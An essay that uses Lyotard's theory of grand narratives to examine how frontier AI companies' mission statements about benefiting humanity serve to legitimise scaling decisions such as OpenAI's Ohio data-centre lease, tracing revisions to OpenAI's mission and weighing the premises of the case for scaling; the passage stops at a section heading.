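# Mission statements about beneficial AGI as grand narratives: can benefit to humanity justify frontier AI development without local accountability?

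## How a grand narrative makes decisions look rightful, according to Lyotard

A grand narrative is a story about humanity's overall direction that makes present institutions and decisions look rightful. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998), who also called it a "metanarrative", made the idea famous in 1979 with a short book on the state of knowledge in wealthy, computerised societies. His examples were stories that European states, universities and revolutionary parties had told about themselves since the eighteenth century.

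Companies that build the most capable AI systems now tell a story of comparable reach, in which they are building artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. If this is a grand narrative in Lyotard's sense, it could lead people to accept very large decisions as rightful even when nobody has to answer for them to the people they affect.

One such decision came in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity on a planned campus in Pike County, in southern Ohio. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will own the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), the chipmaker Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover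 up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. The campus plans include 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

The campus is named after a former uranium enrichment plant. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the plant's site is being extensively cleaned up after decades of radioactive and other contamination. SB Energy holds options to buy just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby and has applied for a permit to fill some streams and wetlands during construction.

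OpenAI gave ordinary business reasons for the agreement, citing growing demand for its products and its expected long-term needs for "frontier training". Most of its announcement concerns jobs, water, power costs and grants in Ohio. Near the end, OpenAI also appeals to its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It expects the capacity to help it keep its lead over other laboratories "in pursuit of our mission".

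OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Such a company makes a scaling decision when it commits more computing power, data centres, money or staff to building more capable models. The Pike County lease is a scaling decision that changes a particular place for decades, while its stated purpose concerns everyone alive. Lyotard's theory offers an account of how such a broad purpose can come to support a local decision.

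### Why knowledge needs a story

*The Postmodern Condition* (Lyotard, 1984) is a report to the Quebec government's council of universities about knowledge rather than business. Its central term is legitimation, the process by which a lawmaker gains the authority to establish a law as a norm. Science also has lawmakers in a loose sense, because somebody must have the authority to rule that a statement counts as scientific only if it is consistent and survives experimental checks. Lyotard thought that the right to decide what is true and the right to decide what is just had been linked since Plato. He expressed the link as a double question: "who decides what knowledge is, and who knows what needs to be decided?"

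Science cannot supply this authority for itself. A researcher who uses the scientific method to prove that the method deserves its standing assumes the conclusion. Defenders of science have therefore relied on stories. In the *Republic*, Plato told of prisoners in a cave who fail to recognise knowledge. Lyotard saw scientists of his own day doing the same when they went on television after a discovery and recounted an epic. He added that governments spend large sums to keep that epic going because they use it to win the public consent their decision makers need.

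Legitimation here means the process by which people come to accept a decision or an authority as rightful, whether or not it is.

### Emancipation and the system of knowledge

According to Lyotard, modern Europe relied mainly on two stories to make decisions look rightful. In the more political story, humanity is the hero. Priests and tyrants have kept people from knowledge that is theirs by right, and people will become free by winning it back. Aoudjit, in *Political Philosophy After Metaphysics*, quotes the Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet, who looked forward to a humanity with "no other master than their own reason". The promised future is self-government, in which laws are just because the citizens who must obey them also make them.

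Lyotard uses schooling to show what this story permits in the present. The French Third Republic based its education policy on the story, and he held that a state turns to it whenever it takes direct control of training "the people" in order to set them on the path of progress. By this reasoning, a ministry that takes over a village school acts for the people, and because the villagers are part of the people, it imposes nothing on them.

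The other story is German and philosophical. Lyotard traced it to the founding of the University of Berlin between 1807 and 1810, and to Fichte, Schleiermacher, Wilhelm von Humboldt and later Hegel. Its hero is what Hegel called spirit, roughly knowledge itself, which comes to understand itself through the history of the sciences and of human institutions. The promised future is a single system in which every branch of learning has its place. Humboldt wanted science to follow its own rules and also to form the character of the nation. The story reconciled these aims because the search for true causes and the pursuit of just ends would coincide in the life of spirit. In the present, the story authorised the university. Philosophers who could see the whole system could tell the state what a state is without having to prove that their work was useful.

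The German story gives knowledge the highest authority, while in the story of emancipation knowledge only informs people about what is possible, and they decide what is right. Scientists may therefore refuse to work for a government they judge unjust, and may even use their expertise to show that the people are not really governing themselves. So although a grand narrative can protect the powerful, anyone who takes it seriously can also use it to challenge those who invoke it.

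Both grand narratives devalued smaller stories. The German idealists saw popular culture and the separate sciences as only "crude versions" of spirit. In the story of emancipation, "the people" was an abstraction that debates and accumulates laws as scientists accumulate results. Actual peoples had their own customs and tales, which were not presented as universal and had no particular goal. Lyotard observed that those who championed "the people" were also destroying this traditional knowledge. They saw its holders as minorities or potential separatists who could only spread ignorance.

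Lyotard discusses other grand narratives more briefly. He thought Marxism had wavered between the two models, and that under Stalin the sciences figured only as citations from the story of the march towards socialism. His introduction also lists "the creation of wealth", the grand narrative most relevant to companies, but he develops it far less than the others.

### Incredulity and the rule of performance

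In the book's most famous line, Lyotard defined the postmodern, "simplifying to the extreme", as "incredulity toward metanarratives". He mentioned outside causes for this loss of belief, including technology after the Second World War, which had shifted attention from ends to means, and a revived capitalism, which had replaced collective goals with the individual enjoyment of goods and services. But he thought the loss of belief had begun with problems in the narratives themselves.

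German idealism required every statement to be justified by its place in a universal process of knowledge. A sceptic could apply the same requirement to idealism itself, and an idealist could meet it only by presupposing that the process exists. The story of emancipation failed because what people should do does not follow from what science finds. In Lyotard's example, "The door is closed" implies nothing about whether anyone should open it. Even a full and true description of the world does not settle what is just, and neither would a correct forecast about AGI.

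Lyotard calls the standard that took over "performativity", or legitimation by results, in which what works efficiently counts as right. It comes from technology, where a move is good if it yields more output for less input. It entered science because experiments need instruments and instruments cost money. Lyotard's phrase is "No money, no proof", and he concludes that the wealthiest have the best chance of being right. Efficient techniques then earn profits, and part of the profits pays for research into better techniques. Frontier developers rely on a cycle of this kind on an enormous scale. OpenAI intends to pay for its Ohio capacity from revenue and investors' capital, and expects the capacity to yield more capable systems that more people and businesses will use.

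Lyotard argued that efficiency can pass for rightness because a body with enough technical power can change the reality in which everyone else has to make their case. Its proofs succeed and its orders take effect, and this success looks like a justification. He granted that judging by efficiency has advantages, since it dispenses with metaphysics and fables and makes people take responsibility for the rules they propose as well as for their statements. But he objected that, by this standard, an unmet need counts only if relieving it makes the system run better. Technocrats may even conclude that society cannot know what it needs, since new technologies keep changing its needs. Individuals are told, "Adapt your aspirations to our ends—or else." Lyotard called this terror, by which he meant gaining efficiency by shutting someone out of the discussion, or threatening to, without having refuted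 them.

A company that speaks of humanity's benefit does not fit easily into this history. Lyotard wrote that states and companies would have to abandon the humanist stories, because power was the only credible goal left to those who finance research. Yet OpenAI put a competitive lead and a universal mission in the same sentence. Lyotard allowed for such a case when he warned that the old solutions to the problem of legitimation might persist in other forms. Fredric Jameson, the American critic who wrote the foreword to the translation of Lyotard's book, went further and suggested that the great stories had gone underground, where they continued to shape thought and action unconsciously.

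A published mission is not an underground narrative. It seems more likely that the two kinds of legitimation support each other here. The story of humanity's benefit provides a goal, which efficiency alone cannot do, and measured performance provides evidence that the company is moving toward it.

### Little narratives

Lyotard proposed the little narrative (*petit récit*) as an alternative both to grand narratives and to performance as the final test of legitimacy. A little narrative is a story that holds for a particular group, without authority over everyone. He found his best examples in science, where a new idea often starts as one researcher's odd proposal and the proper response is "tell me your story". Some proposals change the rules for everyone else in the field. Lyotard called such moves paralogy and valued them more than agreement.

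For society at large, Lyotard concluded that any consensus on rules must be local, meaning that the people currently taking part agree on it and can cancel it. He also proposed giving the public free access to computer data banks, so that groups debating their own rules would have the information they usually lack. He acknowledged that temporary agreements on rules also suit the existing system, because they are cheap and flexible.

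Pike County gives some idea of how a large story can absorb a small one. OpenAI wrote that the county had "helped power America's industrial growth in the 20th century" and could now play a leading role in the next industrial era. Someone living next to the old plant might tell the same history as one of contaminated ground, a long clean-up and neighbours selling options on their land. The facts in the two versions are compatible, but in OpenAI's version the county's past gets its meaning from its place in the nation's progress, much as each science in the German story got its worth from its place in the system.

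### Four features of a grand narrative

Lyotard's theory can apply to frontier AI developers, since they do scientific research and describe themselves as laboratories. The link to science matters because, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi stressed in a critical review of the book, Lyotard's grand narratives are specifically stories about scientific knowledge. Shalizi also complained that the line about incredulity had become a sound bite that replaced the book. His caution is fair, since later writers have used "metanarrative" for almost any large idea. But Lyotard also wrote that once a philosophy of history legitimates knowledge, the institutions that govern social life need legitimation too.

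In his later letters, Lyotard includes among the grand narratives the enrichment of all humanity through capitalist "technoscience", the merging of science and technology into one enterprise. In *The Postmodern Explained*, Lyotard (1993) also distinguishes grand narratives from myths. Both make institutions look rightful, but a myth does so by appealing to an origin, such as a god or an ancestor who founded the order that people should keep to. A grand narrative appeals instead to an Idea that people have yet to realise, such as freedom or socialism. Nobody can yet check a promise about the future of all humanity, and its supporters can treat a setback as a reason to press on.

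Taken together, the two books yield four features by which to recognise a grand narrative.

1. It has a universal subject. The story concerns humanity, the people or reason as a whole, and the speaker claims to act on that subject's behalf.
2. It has a promised future, a condition still to come that would fulfil the subject's history.
3. Someone draws present authority from that future, citing it as the reason why a particular institution may decide something now.
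4. It places local stories beneath it. What particular groups say about their own situation counts as a stage, an illustration or an obstacle, and does not by itself give anyone a reason to stop.

A universal subject and a promised future are common and harmless enough alone. An international vaccination campaign has both. Lyotard worried about the claim to present authority and the ranking of local stories. Neither shows fully in a text, so one has to look at how an institution behaves when somebody objects. In the Ohio case, OpenAI clearly connected its mission to the lease. Its treatment of local stories is harder to judge, because it also promised annual public reports and a compact with specific measures to reflect local priorities. It is debatable whether a story that comes with such concrete promises still belongs in Lyotard's category.

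### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral status

Arguments about AI companies easily confuse two meanings of "legitimate". A decision is legitimate in the first sense if the relevant people believe that whoever made it had the right to, and surveys, votes, investments and protests are evidence of that belief. It is legitimate in the second sense if its maker really did have the right, which is a moral status that only argument about reasons can establish. A decision can be legitimate in one sense without the other. Every household in Pike County might welcome a campus that leaves them with unfair burdens, or oppose one whose benefits to others would justify it.

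Lyotard relied on this difference, though he did not always state it. He used the term "de facto legitimation" for success passing as justification, and he insisted that showing an undertaking to be possible does not show it to be just. The four features help to explain why people might accept a scaling decision as rightful. A story can have all four and also be true, and the decisions that rest on it can be right. Likewise, the growing opposition to data centres in Ohio that Forster described is evidence of what people accept, but it does not show whether the opponents are correct.

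### Habermas's objection

A critic who goes further and calls a decision wrong needs a standard. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and Lyotard's best-known opponent, argued against thinkers such as Lyotard that someone who rejects all universal standards has no ground left for criticism. For Habermas, a norm is right when the people it affects could test the reasons for it in open discussion and accept them. In *Modernity*, he defended the Enlightenment as an unfinished project worth finishing, and Jay (2019), in *Habermas and Postmodernism*, considered no one in the debate a more unflinching defender of it.

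Suppose a critic says it would be wrong for OpenAI to override the residents of Pike County, and OpenAI asks why. If the answer binds only people who already share the residents' outlook, the company can ignore it. But if the answer binds the company too, the critic has appealed to a standard that reaches beyond any one group, which the critic claimed to have given up. Habermas called this a performative contradiction, because the critic's act of arguing assumes the kind of standard that the argument denies.

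Lyotard has to answer the objection because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard*, his 1979 book was prescriptive as well as descriptive. He reported a loss of belief in metanarratives and also held that this loss should be under way. His text contains the materials for an answer. He gave up universal consensus as a test but kept justice, which he called "neither outmoded nor suspect". He also judged the two modern stories by their own demands, which requires no outside standard. A critic of OpenAI can do the same. The company says that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which includes the residents of Pike County, so they may ask how they benefit and who decided that the benefit was enough.

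This reply works only against a developer that professes such a mission, not against one that drops the mission and claims only to be winning. Against that company, Lyotard would have to rely on his rejection of terror, the principle that nobody should gain by silencing others, which looks very much like a universal rule. Habermas's objection therefore holds against rejecting all universal standards, but not against the narrower practice of judging a grand narrative by its own terms. On either philosopher's view, the people of Pike County belong in the discussion. Habermas wanted that discussion to aim at reasons they could all accept, while Lyotard expected the disagreement to last and wanted an idea of justice that did not depend on ending it.

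## What the mission statements say and how they have been rewritten

OpenAI describes its work as a service to humanity. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also say their work has a purpose far larger than selling software. The five companies differ over who should benefit, where the benefit will come from and who gets to decide.

### Five statements of purpose

OpenAI's mission covers "all of humanity". Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* states a similar mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* commits the company to decisions with the best outcomes "for humanity in the long run", which presumably includes people not yet born. Meta instead promises benefits to individuals. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that everyone will have a personal AI agent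 working for their own goals.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the exception. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026 and, according to Quartz, now runs it as a division called SpaceXAI. In SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, the company offers tools for researchers and faster "human scientific discovery". It does not promise that everyone will gain.

Only OpenAI builds its mission around AGI. Google DeepMind expects AGI to bring about "one of the greatest transformations in history", but it attributes the benefits it promises to AI in general. Anthropic's statement does not mention AGI and refers to "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems, meaning systems that people can understand and direct. Zuckerberg prefers the term "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human capacity, and expects its greatest contribution to be invention, not the automation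 of existing jobs. When Musk launched xAI, he described "a good AGI" whose purpose was "just trying to understand the universe", as Fortune (2023) reported.

The companies are vaguest about who decides. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in somebody else's interest, but the Charter gives humanity no way to complain if OpenAI fails to do so. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that key decisions about AI should come from "democratic processes" and not from AI laboratories alone, but he did not name a process. Anthropic calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", which leaves those decisions to the people who interpret the mission, namely the staff and a board elected by stockholders and a special trust. Google DeepMind wants to serve "society's needs and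 expectations" and relies on its "internal culture" to do so.

Zuckerberg gives ordinary people the largest role. He rejects the view that a few experts, or a superintelligence itself, should settle what is best for humanity, and wants people to decide "what matters in their own lives". But they would only be deciding how to use a superintelligence that Meta had already built. Zuckerberg says Meta is giving its independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and he acknowledges that he controls the company as its founder. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, told investors that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

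### How well Lyotard's four features fit

All five companies have something in common with Lyotard's grand narratives, though to different degrees.

| Developer | Universal subject | Promised future | Present authority | Local stories placed beneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Clear: all of humanity | Clear: AGI that benefits everyone | Clear: Altman defends buying computing power by pointing to future prosperity | Uncertain: Altman also promises to minimise "local harms" |
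| Anthropic | Clear: humanity in the long run | Partial: a "technological revolution" that goes well | Clear: the mission has the last word | Uncertain: it counts anyone its actions affect as a "user" |
| Google DeepMind | Clear: humanity, everyone | Clear: a historic transformation | Weak: it relies mainly on past results | Uncertain: it writes only of society as a whole |
| Meta | Partial: every individual, each with different aims | Clear: superintelligence for all | Clear: Meta's leadership would keep power with individuals | Partial: towns appear as examples of progress |
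| SpaceXAI | Weak: human knowledge | Partial: an understanding of the universe | Weak: its Memphis supercomputer supports research | Uncertain: Memphis appears only as a location |

SpaceXAI's mission fits a story about benefit to humanity least well. It is closer to the German story, which centres on knowledge itself. The earlier wording, in xAI's *Our Mission*, was closer still, because the company wanted to advance "our collective understanding of the universe", whereas it now also offers researchers help with "complex challenges". The grander language now comes from the parent company, SpaceX. Fortune (2026) quoted its aim to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", which is a story about humanity's direction, but one in which AGI is at most a means.

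Google DeepMind presents humanity as the subject of its story and promises a historic transformation, but most of its account of itself describes achievements, such as AlphaGo's defeat of a Go world champion and AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. This is closer to what Lyotard called performativity, or justification by results. These achievements can impress even readers who doubt the promised transformation.

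Anthropic calls itself "just one piece of this evolving puzzle", a more modest role than a grand narrative usually gives its hero. Its definition of users matters more. If "users" include everyone its actions affect, they include a family living next to one of its data centres, and Anthropic says it owes users generosity. But it also tells its staff to be "very bold" for humanity's long-run good. It does not say how to choose between these values when a bold action harms a neighbour, except that the mission comes first.

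Meta's letter is the hardest to classify. Zuckerberg wrote that "Humanity is not a monoculture" and that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. Lyotard, who distrusted universal consensus, might have agreed. Yet Zuckerberg ends with "the arc of human civilization", which he thinks has bent towards giving people more power. This is the story of emancipation in almost its original form. He also compares communities such as Richland Parish, Louisiana, to towns that once brought in railroads. Teachers there received a $50,000 bonus this year because Meta's data centre raised tax revenue. The bonus is a substantial benefit to them, but Zuckerberg uses the parish to illustrate where history is going, and its success doesn't show how Meta would treat a parish that refused a data centre.

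### OpenAI's revisions from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has the longest documentary record. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Its founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced their post with this wording on the day it appeared, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), still has its original date but ends the phrase at "as possible". The edit removed the sentence's only limit on distribution, though it may have been meant only to tidy an awkward phrase.

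The 2018 Charter replaced "digital intelligence" with AGI, and "most likely to benefit" with "ensure". OpenAI softened this stronger claim by adding that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was revising a different mission statement in its tax returns. American nonprofits describe their mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. In the filing for 2018, OpenAI dropped its wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities". For 2020 it cut "as a whole" after "humanity". For 2021 it changed "most likely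 to benefit" to "benefits", and instead of wanting to "help the world build safe AI technology", it now intended to "develop and responsibly deploy" that technology itself. For 2022 it added "safely". For 2024 it replaced the whole passage with the Charter's single sentence about AGI and all of humanity, which did not include "safely", "widely and evenly distributed" or "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

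OpenAI's nine filings contain six wordings of its mission statement, and so five changes, not the six that Gioino (2026) counted in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The word "safely" appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every filing before the one for 2024, as Gioino wrote. Gioino's broader point still holds, since all of those earlier filings mentioned safe AI technology in some form.

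Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, drew attention to the deletion after reading the form, which became public in November 2025, a month after OpenAI restructured its business. Ebrahim concluded that the changes "explicitly signal" that profits take priority over safety. He also argued that if the mission does not mention safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. He acknowledged that OpenAI still writes about safety elsewhere, including on its website, where it states that the mission requires advancing capability, safety and positive impact together.

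OpenAI came closest to replying in a passage that Gioino quoted. The company said it had "rephrased" its mission and planned to fulfil it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal," it wrote.

The dates partly support OpenAI. The mission it gave in 2024, without "safely", was a sentence it had published six years earlier. The old tax wording was also a poor guide to what the company was doing. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and accepted billions of dollars from Microsoft, yet for years afterwards it told the IRS that it was not constrained by a need for financial return. Deleting "safely" from such unreliable wording does not show that OpenAI is indifferent to safety.

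Ebrahim's argument about oversight is stronger. The Charter follows the mission sentence with a section on long-term safety, but the tax return gives only that sentence. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, states its mission in the same words as the tax return. A critic of the board could once cite the word "safely", but now has to argue that unsafe AGI would not benefit humanity. That is a good argument, but the directors decide whether to accept it.

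### Two statements side by side

On April 26, 2026, Altman published *Our principles*, which kept the mission sentence and listed five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The abbreviation "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in Altman's text, though his text is more than twice as long. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reported that OpenAI now focused less on AGI and more on putting its technology into wide use, and that its promise to step aside for a safer project was gone. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the focus had moved from long-term risks to present questions of power and prosperity, possibly in response to political pressure.

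In a blog post from the same month, quoted by Desmarais, Altman had given his own reason for talking less about AGI. He compared it to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. The new text is also in tension with the mission it repeats, since Altman wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone."

Under "adaptability", Altman pledged that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, but he did not mention the Charter or explain why its promise to stop competing was missing. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. In August the Charter was still on its website, and the introduction still described it, in the present tense, as "the principles we use", so it was unclear which principles OpenAI could be held to.

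### A story with an owner

Unlike a mission statement, which a company owns and can easily edit, Lyotard's grand narratives belonged to a culture. A minister of the French Third Republic could appeal to the people's emancipation but could not delete the inconvenient parts of the idea.

Rewriting a mission statement makes it harder to judge a company by its own terms. OpenAI has dropped openness, even distribution, safety and freedom from financial pressure from the mission in its tax return. Critics could have used all four against its later decisions.

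A company can have honest reasons for revising its principles. OpenAI warned in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and it dropped openness from its tax filing for the same year. Altman now considers OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry". A company that never changed its principles while its technology changed this fast would also be hard to trust, though for different reasons. Companies also can't completely erase their earlier wording. Conn's copy preserved the founders' "safely", and Ebrahim could find the later deletion because the IRS makes nonprofits' filings public.

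Still, the edits to the mission have a pattern. OpenAI removed or loosened limits on how it would pursue the goal, but it kept the beneficiary in every revision, eventually as "all of humanity". Rival companies tell versions of the same story about benefiting humanity, which is far older than any of them. The comparison with Lyotard therefore holds better for this borrowed story than for the companies' individual mission statements.

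Because of this difference, critics can draw on some ideas that a company cannot delete. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, gives human control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI may rewrite that sentence too, but residents of Pike County could still appeal to the older idea behind it, that people should govern themselves.

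## How the story leads from humanity's benefit to a decision to scale

A company whose mission is to benefit humanity needs several further claims to justify leasing 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Ohio, because it could also pursue that mission by campaigning for better laws or testing the models that other firms build. Frontier developers have published these claims, though they seldom set them out together.

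In one passage of his September 2025 essay *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman went almost all the way from humanity's benefit to a decision to scale. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or give every student on earth a personal tutor. With too little computing power, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He thus based a production target on benefits he introduced with "maybe." The only choice he presented was between two benefits, so the reader never has to weigh a benefit against somebody's loss.

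### From benefit to scaling in six steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could benefit everyone.
2. Somebody will build it whether or not this company does.
3. Who builds it affects how well it turns out.
4. Only a company at the frontier can influence the outcome.
5. Staying at the frontier requires scale.
6. Therefore this company should scale.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the promise of benefit unusually specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In an earlier essay, from January 2026, he treated the arrival of powerful AI as unavoidable, describing "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

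Anthropic relies on this inevitability to explain why it builds something it considers dangerous. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues call the company's position a "calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. They add that commercial success is central to the mission because it lets the company research frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

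OpenAI tied influence to the frontier in its 2018 Charter. To deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, it wrote, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The Charter does not explain why. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) offers four reasons:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
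- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

The same essay explains why the frontier requires scale. In the mid-2010s, some of Anthropic's future staff noticed that larger systems were consistently more capable and that the computation going into the largest ones was growing tenfold every year. In 2019, several of the company's future founders worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with greater size and more training data. These formulas make spending on computation a fairly predictable way to get a better model.

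Altman connected humanity's benefit to the decision to scale in the principles he published in April 2026. He conceded that some of what OpenAI does looks "weird", including "buying huge amounts of compute [computing power] while our revenue is relatively small". He attributed this and the company's push to build data centres around the world to "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity".

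That sentence links shared benefit directly to more computing power, without mentioning rivals or the frontier. Altman's argument takes fewer steps because he thinks prosperity will reach everyone only if AI is cheap and plentiful, which requires a great deal of infrastructure. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar gave the business version of this argument, a day after the company cut the price of one model by 80%. She describes the same cycle of revenue and capacity that the Ohio lease relies on, and expects it to make AI cheaper as well as more capable.

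### The case at its strongest

The argument can be made to someone who distrusts a company's motives and is unsure that AGI is near. It starts from a fair chance that several firms and at least one foreign government will build very powerful systems within a few years, and that a careless builder could do irreversible harm. A careful company that left the field would not prevent this, and would lose its place among the few organisations that decide how to train and release such systems. Staying out would also do harm, because some patients will die while waiting for treatments that AI could have found sooner. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between building the technology recklessly and too fast, and either depriving humanity of it or leaving it to authoritarian powers.

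The developers have also named conditions under which they would stop. OpenAI promised in its Charter to assist a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman names no trigger in his newer principles, but he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that AI safety might prove "an essentially unsolvable problem". In that case, it said, nobody should develop very advanced systems, and its own job would be to sound the alarm. It thought the signs might be hard to spot, so it proposed to act as though the problem could be unsolvable until it had enough evidence that it was not.

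Even so, an argument with many premises is less certain than any one of them. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. A defender can answer that people sensibly insure against far less likely events. But fire insurance does not normally make a fire more likely, whereas Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

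### What would count against the premises

All five premises are at least partly empirical, so evidence could weaken them. The claim that AGI could benefit everyone is the hardest to test, because failure to do so now doesn't show that it never could. Forecasts with dates are easier to test. If most major diseases are still incurable in 2036, Amodei's hopes for AI will have been too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts that potential more than he argues for it.

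The case for scaling depends most on the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. That claim is partly self-fulfilling, since five developers might each go ahead because they expect the other four to. Events in the autumn of 2026 challenged it. In September Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

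In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has captured the patterns in text before its developers train it for particular tasks. No laboratory would cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures, which laboratories rarely share.

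By early December these were still proposals. They suggest that leading companies think they can choose the pace of AGI, though not that it will never come. This matters because a company has to scale to stay at the frontier when its rivals scale. If they all slowed down together, each could keep its influence with fewer data centres.

Foreign competition is the companies' best remaining defence of the premise. In a policy paper on American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States had none. An agreement among American firms would not bind Chinese ones. The premise would lose most of its force only if developers in both countries kept to a limit that outsiders could check.

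Who builds AGI matters only if careful and careless developers produce different results. Amodei hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but he acknowledged that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. If competition pushes every company into the same shortcuts, the rules of the market matter more than which company wins. Karpf similarly argued that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable. Each developer may also believe that it is the most responsible, though at most one can be right.

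The premise about influence conflates studying frontier models with owning them. Anthropic's four reasons show that safety researchers need access to large models, but not that every safety-minded organisation has to build its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. If that works, people will be able to study frontier models without running a frontier developer. Influence over industry norms is a better reason to own the models, since rivals are more likely to copy a company that succeeds.

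Keeping up with the frontier can also turn into pushing it forward. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it had at first kept Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic alleges that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic later released models that advanced the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. By September 2026 Karpf was describing Anthropic as the company winning the race.

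Evidence on whether frontier AI requires ever more computing power is now mixed. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figure excludes the computing power needed to serve customers, and the largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

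Drawing on Kaplan's figure, backslashN (2026) argued on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that many proposed international agreements would fail if dangerous models could come from smaller computing clusters, because the proposals rely on monitoring large ones. If building frontier models takes less computation, a company has less reason to build huge campuses, but governments will also find it harder to stop others from building AGI.

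Even if all five premises are true, none of them establishes the "should" in the conclusion. As in Lyotard's example of the closed door, an accurate description of the race to AGI does not settle what a company may do to other people to take part. The conclusion also depends on a moral premise that the benefit justifies the burdens scaling imposes on others. There must also be a reason for this particular company to scale, since the Charter allows that OpenAI's mission could succeed through someone else.

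### Barkett's four rhetorical moves

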